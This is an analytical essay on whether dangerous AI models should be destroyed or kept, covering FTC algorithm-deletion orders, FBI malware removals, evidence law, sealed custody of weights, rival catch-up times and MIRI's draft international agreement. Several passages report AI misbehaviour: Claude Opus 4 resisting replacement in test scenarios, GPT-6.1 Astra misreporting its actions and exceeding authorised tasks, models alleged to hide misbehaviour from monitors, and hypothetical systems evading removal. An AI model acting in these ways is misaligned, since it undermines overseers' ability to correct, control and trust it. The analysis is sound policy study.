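The closest legal practice is algorithmic disgorgement, in which an authority orders a company to delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had taken Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days after the order took effect to delete the data and everything derived from them, including "any algorithms or equations". The company had 30 days to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the material with, a first step in tracing copies.

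The consultancy had little left to protect by then and did not oppose the order. The FTC's lawyers were dealing with its bankruptcy trustee. The FTC also settled with the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, who both had to delete the data and any related work product. That was sensible, because people can keep a company's data after it collapses.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face data it had derived without users' consent, and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users. Each deletion required a sworn statement. The FTC could demand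 records and interview staff, but it did not require an outside technical check that the models were gone.

Everalbum renamed itself Paravision, and its compliance report covers the deletions in a single sentence, which refers the FTC to sworn statements the company had already submitted. The report shows only that the company swore it had destroyed the algorithms, though the law firm Mintz (2024) takes it as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. Paravision also told the FTC that it still sold face recognition, now trained only on images from public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers.

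Later orders followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes two settlements proposed in 2023, one requiring Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and the other requiring an education technology company to delete models built with pupils' data. In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. In 2024 the security company Avast had to delete products and algorithms derived from browsing records it had sold.

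These orders are meant to deprive a company of something it made by breaking the law, not to contain a dangerous system. If a copy of Everalbum's old face model survives on a backup tape, the company has broken its commitment, but the harm is limited until someone uses the copy. An oath backed by the threat of prosecution is a reasonable safeguard there, but it would be a poor one for a model that could cause a disaster from a single remaining copy, especially since an executive can swear in good faith that every copy was deleted and be mistaken.

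The legal scholar Tiffany Li argues that destroying a model is more effective than deleting the data alone, because the data leave an imprint on the model. According to DataEthics.eu, she also argues in "Algorithmic Destruction" that the remedy does not undo the harm already done to people's privacy and is no substitute for regulating how companies develop and use AI. Another scholar, Wilf-Townsend, says "disgorgement" is the wrong word for these orders, because they govern what a company does next and do not recover past profits. Jotwell explains that this distinction could preserve the FTC's power to order model destruction after the Supreme Court in 2021 limited the agency's ability to recover money.

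Straub (2023) makes the main objection to the remedy in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, arguing that destroying models punishes the public by throwing away valuable data and possible advances. He proposes that the authorities make the models available for public use instead. That is a serious proposal when deletion is a penalty for how a company got the data for an otherwise unobjectionable photo classifier, but when the purpose is to stop a system that has escaped its developer's control, releasing the model would be close to the worst possible outcome.

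### Deleting software from other people's machines

Police forces have more relevant experience with malware, which they have deleted from thousands of computers without asking the owners first.

| Operation | Machines | Authority | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, April 2021 | A network that had infected about 1.6 million computers | Joint police operation in eight countries, with the removal file sent from servers outside the US | Other malware that Emotet had already installed |
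| Exchange web shells, April 2021 | Hundreds of US mail servers | Warrant from a federal court in Texas | The security flaw that let the hackers in, and any other malware |
| PlugX, ending January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania | Infected machines that never made contact, and unplugged USB drives |

Emotet was a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented out to deliver other malware. In January 2021 police took over the servers that controlled it and used them to send the infected machines a file that German federal police had prepared. The file cut the machines off from the criminals immediately and removed Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave administrators three months to examine their computers before the evidence disappeared.

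A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. Hackers had planted web shells on servers running Microsoft Exchange, and many owners had not removed them. The FBI copied each shell as evidence, then used the shell itself to send the server a command to delete it. The PlugX malware, which the US Justice Department attributes to hackers working for China, had a built-in self-delete command. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of a server that the infected computers contacted for instructions, so the FBI could use it to send the command.

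All three depended on conditions that might not hold for a runaway AI system. The investigators knew what the software looked like, controlled a channel to it, and could send a command or file that it would accept. A system that resists shutdown may change its file names, stop contacting any server under police control, and ignore instructions. On the other hand, a frontier model needs far more powerful hardware than malware does, so fewer machines could run it at a useful speed. But a model is easier to store than to run, and a removal campaign aimed at running copies would miss the dormant ones, just as the FBI's command could not reach PlugX on an unplugged USB drive.

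The American warrants also covered only computers in the United States. Since 2016, federal rules have let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts, but not in other countries. The FBI deleted one narrowly defined program from each machine and left everything else alone. It would be much harder to write a warrant for a model that an owner had downloaded legally, or for a descendant that no one could confidently identify.

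### The case for keeping the weights

The FBI's practice of copying a web shell before deleting it reflects a general need to preserve evidence. Logs record what the agents did, but investigators who also have the weights can sometimes learn things that nobody thought to log. They can run the same model again under different conditions to find out whether it would repeat the behaviour, whether a particular instruction triggered it, and whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped it. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception.

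Keeping the weights can also help investigators search for other copies. If they find a suspicious model on a server, they could compare its answers or its weights with the original's. A developer that had deleted the weights could still keep a hash, a short code calculated from the file, but a hash identifies only exact copies because changing a single weight changes the hash.

Destroying the weights may also break the law if a lawsuit or federal investigation is under way or expected. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the information cannot be restored or replaced and its loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the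 jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, knowingly destroying a record or object with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Both laws leave some room for a real emergency. A developer that deletes a model because it fears an imminent escape lacks the intent to obstruct that section 1519 requires. It might have trouble convincing a prosecutor of this, though, if the deleted model was also the best evidence of its own negligence. The safer course is to tell the court and the investigators first and let them object or take a copy. The FTC's orders already allow for preservation. Everalbum could keep material that the law required it to preserve, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why, and deleted it within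 30 days of the duty ending. The AI Kill Switch Act goes further and includes a duty to preserve weights.

OpenAI now has a pressing reason to preserve its models, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he seeks injunctions, restitution, civil penalties and disgorgement. Disgorgement here means giving up profits, not deleting models. No court has ruled on the claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After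 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's response that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

The research model could be important evidence for either side. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how the model behaved in tests, and Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour from monitors. Experts for either side might want to rerun those tests. The case is in a state court, so federal Rule 37(e) does not apply, but California has its own penalties for destroying evidence. OpenAI had notice well before the suit, because Bonta's office served it with an investigative subpoena in October.

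In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It is concerned about retiring models partly because some users value a particular model and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its concerns.

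The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and when the scenario left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. If that is right, a policy of destroying models could give a capable system a reason to resist even a temporary halt. However, the evidence comes only from these scenarios, and nobody has shown that promising to keep the weights changes what a model does in them. Anthropic is also addressing the problem through training, which may matter more.

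Anthropic first followed the full process with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi praised the policy in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. But the policy does not cover models that were never released or put to significant use, so Anthropic could destroy one that misbehaved during training without breaking its commitment.

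No frontier developer has publicly reported destroying a model because it was dangerous. Developers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space, and one of them may have deleted something alarming without announcing it. The nearest recent example is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October 2026 release OpenAI shelved. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

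OpenAI cancelled the release, but Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model, the version that later rounds of training build on, for future generations of GPT-6. It also reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the deception and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says more cautiously that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base. The plan makes sense if the deception came from the later training, but if it came from the base, OpenAI would be building its next models on the source of the problem. OpenAI needs the shelved model to find out which is true.

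### Sealed custody

People who favour destruction reply that someone can steal or restart whatever the developer keeps. An employee might copy the weights, a foreign intelligence service might break in, or new managers might decide that the old fears were exaggerated. Barnett and colleagues gave protection of weights from theft only a medium rating for technical readiness. A developer that promises to keep weights for the lifetime of the company also accepts a risk that accumulates over time. For illustration, if the storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over a decade and 26% over 30 years.

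Sealed custody is a possible compromise between deleting the weights and keeping them. The developer would encrypt one copy, delete the others and give up sole control of the key. The restricted storage that OpenAI used in July partly does this, but OpenAI still decides alone when the models in it can return to use. With a proper seal, opening the copy would require the agreement of people who gain nothing from opening it.

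In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing. The method chooses a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at zero is the key, then gives each person a different point on its curve. Any *k* points determine the curve, just as two points determine a straight line, so *k* people can combine their points to recover the key. With fewer points, every possible key remains equally likely.

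Suppose that five custodians, including the developer, a court, a regulator and an outside evaluator, each hold one share of the decryption key, and that any three can decrypt the file together. A thief would have to steal the encrypted file and three shares. The arrangement also makes it easier to destroy the model later. If three custodians destroy their shares, the remaining two can't decrypt the file, so the model is lost without anyone having to find the file. Custodians could agree to do this on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the end of a lawsuit.

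Studying a model is harder than storing it, because researchers have to unlock it to run it. American courts already face a similar problem with valuable source code, and they often let the other side's experts read it only on an offline computer in a locked room. A frontier model would need a small cluster of specialised chips instead of one computer, and it might try to escape while the experts were running it. Researchers would need strict limits on what anyone could take out of the room, including the model's outputs, because someone with enough of them could train a distilled copy.

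Smallpox is again the nearest precedent. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it restricted the remaining stocks to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and began to inspect them. Its member states have discussed destroying the stocks since the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed the decision so that research could continue. Supporters of custody can point out that neither official stock has caused an outbreak. Opponents can reply that the vials found in 2014 were outside both laboratories, and that a temporary arrangement has lasted for more than 40 years.

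Keeping the weights under seal does not make a copy that the system has already hidden elsewhere any safer, though investigators could compare that copy with the sealed original. Custody is most convincing for a model that never left its developer's machines and that courts or researchers still need. It is least convincing when the custodians are all subject to the same government or depend on the same company for money, because that government or company may be able to have the seal opened on its own.

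## Whether destroying the code prevents another system

An equivalent system may still appear after a developer deletes every copy it has of a dangerous model, along with the training code. The developer's own staff could rebuild it, a rival could reach the same capability through its own research, or a copy that the deletion missed could surface. The code is scarce only if all three routes are slow or closed.

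### An upper limit on the delay

Rebuilding a system takes less work than building it did. The staff remember which methods worked, and they can skip the failed experiments, which can use more computing power than the final training run. They still need chips, data and time for that run, and they would have to rewrite any undocumented software. They would also have to work without the deleted model's help. If AI assistance accounts for most of the doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, losing all of it could stretch six months of work to nearly a year, but the company could use an older model or rent a competitor's.

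A rival doesn't need the deleted files to build a similar system. The leading laboratories hire from one another, read the same published research and buy similar chips. If a company announced that it had destroyed a system for being too capable, the others would also learn that such a system is possible.

A leaked copy is the fastest route to another system, because whoever has it needs only the hardware to run it. The developer cannot prove that no such copy exists.

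Let *R* be the time the developer would need to rebuild the system and *L* the time by which its nearest rival lags behind. If no copy has leaked, the delay *D* that destruction gains is at most the shorter of the two:

*D* ≤ min(*R*, *L*)

If the staff need nine months to rebuild the system and the rival is four months behind, destroying the code delays another system by at most four months. If a copy has leaked, the delay lasts at most until that copy surfaces, which may be immediately. The rival's four-month lag is counted from when the developer first builds the system, so a company that spends two months deciding whether to destroy the code can gain at most two more.

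A developer's promise not to rebuild, or a government ban on its rebuilding, lengthens the time until the developer has another system (*R*) but doesn't change its lead over competitors (*L*). A company that acts alone can therefore delay the next system by no more than its lead.

Destroying the code does not prevent another developer from building an equally capable system, but that system would not necessarily be as dangerous. If the deleted model was deceptive because of a mistake in its training, another developer might match its abilities without making the same mistake. But if any system with those abilities would be hard to control, every developer that builds one will recreate the danger.

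### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early 2026, the leading companies' models had almost the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored 155.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March with 156.1. These differences are well within the margin of error, since Epoch's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.4 to 163.1. If any one of the three companies had destroyed its model that March, the other two would still have had an equivalent.

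The index mostly covers released models. Laboratories also have unreleased ones, so a company's true lead may be longer or shorter than its public scores suggest.

Once an open-weight model matches the destroyed system, anyone can download an equivalent. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded in November 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, although the best closed model was by then well ahead of both.

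The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's figure by that factor would give a lag of nearly eight months. The paper adds that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

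The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so deleting a model because of its hacking ability would gain little time. Later that month, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

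The lag between closed models and open ones has also varied in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

All of these figures describe released models. Competitors can copy a released model's features, test it at length and train on its answers. They could do none of this with a model that never left its developer's network, so destroying an unreleased model might gain more time than the averages suggest.

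A country that acts alone faces the same limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. It also estimates that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Both estimates are rough, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence.

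### The falling cost of the same capability

After the nearest rival catches up, others follow as the same capability takes less computation to reach. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold drop each year.

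If a training run costs *C*₀ today and the computation it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, its cost after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

With *g* at 3, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and $37 million after three. Very few companies can spend a billion dollars on one training run, but hundreds could afford $37 million. The formula holds the price of computing constant, although chips are also getting cheaper, but it leaves out the added cost of salaries, data and failed experiments.

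Estimates of *g* differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two close to Ho's: a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of around 3 from a study of open models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, report higher values, though still broadly consistent with earlier work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a severalfold yearly drop, possibly tenfold or more. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which puts *g* between 16 and 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025.

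| Value of *g* | Where it comes from | $1 billion run after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of Ho's range (halving every 14 months) | $552 million | $168 million |
| 3 | Ho's central estimate, rounded | $333 million | $37 million |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | $250 million | $16 million |
| 5.3 | Fast end of Ho's range (halving every 5 months) | $189 million | $6.8 million |
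| 10 | Epoch AI's "possibly" | $100 million | $1 million |
| 16 | MIRI, low | $63 million | $244,000 |
| 60 | MIRI, high | $17 million | $4,600 |

The $4,600 figure for training a frontier model is not a reliable basis for planning, because the last two rows take a trend measured over about two years and extend it for another three. MIRI's figures also include later stages of training, which Ho's study of initial training leaves out. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* accepts a 16- to 26-fold yearly drop as a measure of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but considers it too high as a measure of progress in the methods themselves. Developers may have learned to train for the benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference.

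The lower rows are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A constant *g* is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch from older networks that read text one word at a time to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The gains also depended heavily on scale, and the total gain for very small models was only about eightfold. The cost of re-creating a system may therefore change little for years and then drop suddenly.

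Epoch AI also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may really be better training data. If so, an order to destroy the weights and training code could leave the developer with much of its advantage unless the order also covered the data.

### Nuclear weapons and smallpox

The best argument that destruction can last comes from the history of nuclear weapons. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the spread of the bomb and interviewed its designers. They argue that much of what designers know is tacit, meaning it exists in practised skill and not in words, equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing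 them than copying them.

Their evidence includes how badly the first atomic bomb designers misjudged the job. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

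Training a large model also takes skills that aren't written down. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If that is even roughly right, breaking up a team of these people might delay a successor longer than deleting the team's files.

But the comparison fails for the finished product. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and copy by impersonal means, including in computer files. Model weights fit that definition. Someone who steals them can run the model without knowing how it was trained, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a long list of specialists, as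 Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The timescales also differ, since uninvention takes about a generation and a dismissed AI team could be working for a competitor within weeks.

Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, governments would have to dismantle the whole system that produces the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. By that standard, deleting one model is a small step, because it leaves the chips, the staff and the company in place.

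Self-improving systems might eventually make the nuclear comparison more accurate. If models do most of the research, the staff may lose track of why methods work, and some unwritten skill will exist only in the weights. Deleting the weights would then destroy knowledge that no person could supply. Nobody has measured how much of this knowledge the staff have already lost at any laboratory.

In the case of smallpox, governments were still arguing over whether to destroy the official virus stocks when synthesis emerged as a possible way to recreate the virus without them. Destroying the stocks seemed to be a way to complete eradication. *Killing a Killer* asked whether it would be a genuine victory or a symbolic gesture offering only an illusion of security. In 2018 researchers reported that they had synthesized horsepox, a related virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus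 Infections* concludes that such advances, and the possibility of forgotten samples, make destroying the stocks pointless. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, considered the concern about synthesis valid but saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning.

Deleting an AI system's code may be more promising than the smallpox debate suggests. Scientists had already published the virus's genetic information, so destroying the samples could never have destroyed that information, whereas a laboratory's unpublished training methods may exist nowhere else. In other ways, preventing another AI system is harder than preventing the return of smallpox. A rival doesn't need to reproduce a particular model, because a different design with the same abilities will do. It can also earn a great deal of money by succeeding, while nobody has a commercial reason to bring back smallpox.

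### When the code might really be scarce

The case for destruction is strongest when one developer is far ahead. If the nearest rival is three years behind instead of four months, deletion could delay the next such system by up to three years, as long as the staff do not rebuild it and no copy has escaped. Governments could use that time to agree on rules, and researchers could look for ways to control the next system.

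A lead like that might come from a secret method. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A laboratory that kept a discovery of that size secret could pull well ahead of competitors improving at the normal rate. Rivals might not find it for years, because such breakthroughs are hard to predict.

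Deleting the code would achieve less if the discovery behind it were simple. An engineer who had worked on the transformer, for example, could write down its central idea from memory in a few lines of mathematics. Deletion is more effective against a method made up of thousands of small settings and fixes that no one person remembers. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of discovery Anthropic was protecting when it redacted METR's report.

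The argument is stronger still if the system would build its successor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking per researcher. If the company destroyed those systems, people would have to continue the work at roughly their old pace, and rebuilding could take far longer than at a laboratory today. Forethought calls its analysis "necessarily speculative". Even in this scenario, a rival only a few months behind could soon have a similar automated workforce, in which case the delay would last no longer than those few months.

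As of the end of 2026, public evidence does not show that any developer is in this position. The leading companies were level in the spring, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is far from Forethought's scenario. A company could still have a secret lead, but the people most likely to know about it would work for that company, which would have to give up the lead.

### MIRI's draft international agreement

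If rivals limit how long destroying the code can delay another system, a longer delay requires slowing them too. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement to do this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. Many experts put the risk lower, but the full paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

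The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to extend it to every country. A technical body would run the system day to day, subject to a veto by either country. The rules for a training run would depend on the total number of arithmetic operations it performs.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance reporting, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
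| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, when further training a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the agreement would ban training any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could visit these sites, install cameras and measure power use. A country suspected of hiding something would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster just within the limit would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁴.

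Better methods would soon undermine a limit on computing power alone. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, regulators would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on spreading training across unmonitored sites. It would allow research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease.

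Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Under the agreement, governments would in effect be trying to control the tacit knowledge that remains after the code is deleted. The chip limits would also help. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that some improvements produce gains only in large training runs, so researchers restricted to small ones might never find out that an idea works.

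Scher and colleagues propose a halt with inspections, perhaps lasting decades, and their agreement would destroy very little. Countries could keep their chips, and people could keep using existing models, because the proposal accepts that nobody can recall weights that are already public. They considered eliminating the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra time wasn't clearly worth giving up the benefits of current AI.

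### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as greater transparency, and expect leaders to go further once they understand the danger. That may be optimistic, because leaders who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others have a strong reason to cheat, even if they are wrong.

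States have cheated on such agreements before. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned one, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. A large training run is harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed. If inspections and sanctions fail, the agreement lets its members disrupt a project by other means, such as sabotage, which has its own problems.

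Some people who take the danger just as seriously oppose the ban on research. They would rather development continue slowly under supervision, because more capable models could help solve the problem of controlling AI. Scher and colleagues reply that models capable enough to help might already be too dangerous to trust, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. No experiment has settled this disagreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* addresses objections of this kind, which accept that loss of control is a realistic prospect, and sets aside those that dismiss it.

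The chip limit may also be stricter than it needs to be. According to Epoch AI's speculative estimate, xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about 960 years to do the same. If efficiency improved threefold each year, six years of progress would cut that to about a year. If it improved sixteenfold each year, two and a half years of progress would be enough. The right limit therefore depends on the same uncertain value of *g* as the cost of re-creation. The evidence that small models benefit less from new methods favours a looser limit. Scher and colleagues prefer to start with a low limit because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

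Civil libertarians would object to a system that registers computers and monitors what scientists work on. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since it could leave a few people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence soon.

Timing is the most serious difficulty for an emergency involving a self-improving system. The draft mainly controls training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for simply running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Since then, models have taken on a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Illinois experiment would have fallen far below the limits on computing power, though the research rules might have covered it.

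Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They warn that once a model can do much of AI research by itself, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive and might prove impossible. MIRI has since published work on covert training across scattered sites and on how the limits are affected when models gain ability by computing for longer as they run. For such cases, the draft requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot rule out prohibited use.

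## When destruction is worth more than a halt

Whether to delete a halted system depends on how much risk deletion removes and how much the files are still worth. An expected-value calculation can compare the two using only five quantities.

### A decision model

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that the alarm is right and the system really is dangerous |
| *L* | The loss if a dangerous system runs on |
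| *r_h* | The residual risk after a halt, meaning the chance that the dangerous system runs again |
| *r_d* | The residual risk after destruction |
| *D* | The value destroyed, meaning everything the weights, code and records could still have been used for |

*L* and *D* are sums of money here, not the lag and delay of the earlier formula.

After a halt, the expected loss is *p* × *r_h* × *L*. After destruction it is *p* × *r_d* × *L*, plus *D*. The developer loses *D* whether or not the alarm was right, so *p* does not reduce it. Destruction is the better choice only if its total is smaller, which means

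*p*(*r_h* − *r_d*)*L* > *D*

The left side is the most that destruction can be worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alarm has a 10% chance of being right, the loss would be $1 trillion, and the residual risk is 2% after a halt and 1% after destruction. The gap is then 0.01, so destruction is worth at most 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the files are worth more than that, the developer should keep them.

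| Case | *p* | *L* | Gap | Most that destruction is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | $1 trillion | 0.01 | $1 billion |
| The alarm is certainly right | 1 | $1 trillion | 0.01 | $10 billion |
| The loss is ten times larger | 0.1 | $10 trillion | 0.01 | $10 billion |
| Storage is poor | 0.1 | $1 trillion | 0.1 | $10 billion |
| Storage is very good | 0.1 | $1 trillion | 0.0001 | $10 million |
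| Certain alarm, enormous loss, a halt as good as destruction | 1 | $100 trillion | 0 | Nothing |

Since the three numbers are multiplied together, a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect. But *p* and *L* also determine what a halt is worth. In the starting case, a halt avoids an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r_h*)*L*, or $98 billion, compared with letting the system run. This justifies spending up to $98 billion on a halt, but giving up only $1 billion more to delete the files. Danger is a good reason to halt a system, but deletion is worth more than a halt only if it leaves less residual risk. In the last row, the danger is a thousand times greater than at the start, but deletion adds nothing because the residual risk is the same either way.

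The gap depends mostly on storage. Let *s* be the chance that someone takes the stored files and runs them. After destruction the remaining danger comes from elsewhere, either a copy that the deletion missed or an equivalent system that a rival builds. If these risks are independent of *s* and a halt leaves them unchanged, then

*r_h* − *r_d* = *s*(1 − *r_d*)

With *s* at 2%, the gap is nearly two percentage points if the other routes are almost closed, but only 0.2 points if another such system is 90% likely to appear anyway. The gap could be negative if investigators needed the original weights to recognise a hidden copy.

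### The value of waiting

The formula treats deletion as a one-time decision, but the developer can also halt the system now and decide about deletion later. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing natural land. Building on a wilderness cannot be undone, so it can be better to wait a year and learn more about what the land is worth before deciding whether to build.

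Waiting has this value only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible option and a chance to learn. A halted AI system usually meets all three conditions. Suppose that a review would settle whether the alarm was right, and let *w* be the chance that a system that really is dangerous gets loose during the review. Waiting adds an expected loss of *pwL*. It saves *D* whenever the alarm turns out to be false. Ignoring very small terms, waiting is better than immediate destruction if

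*pwL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

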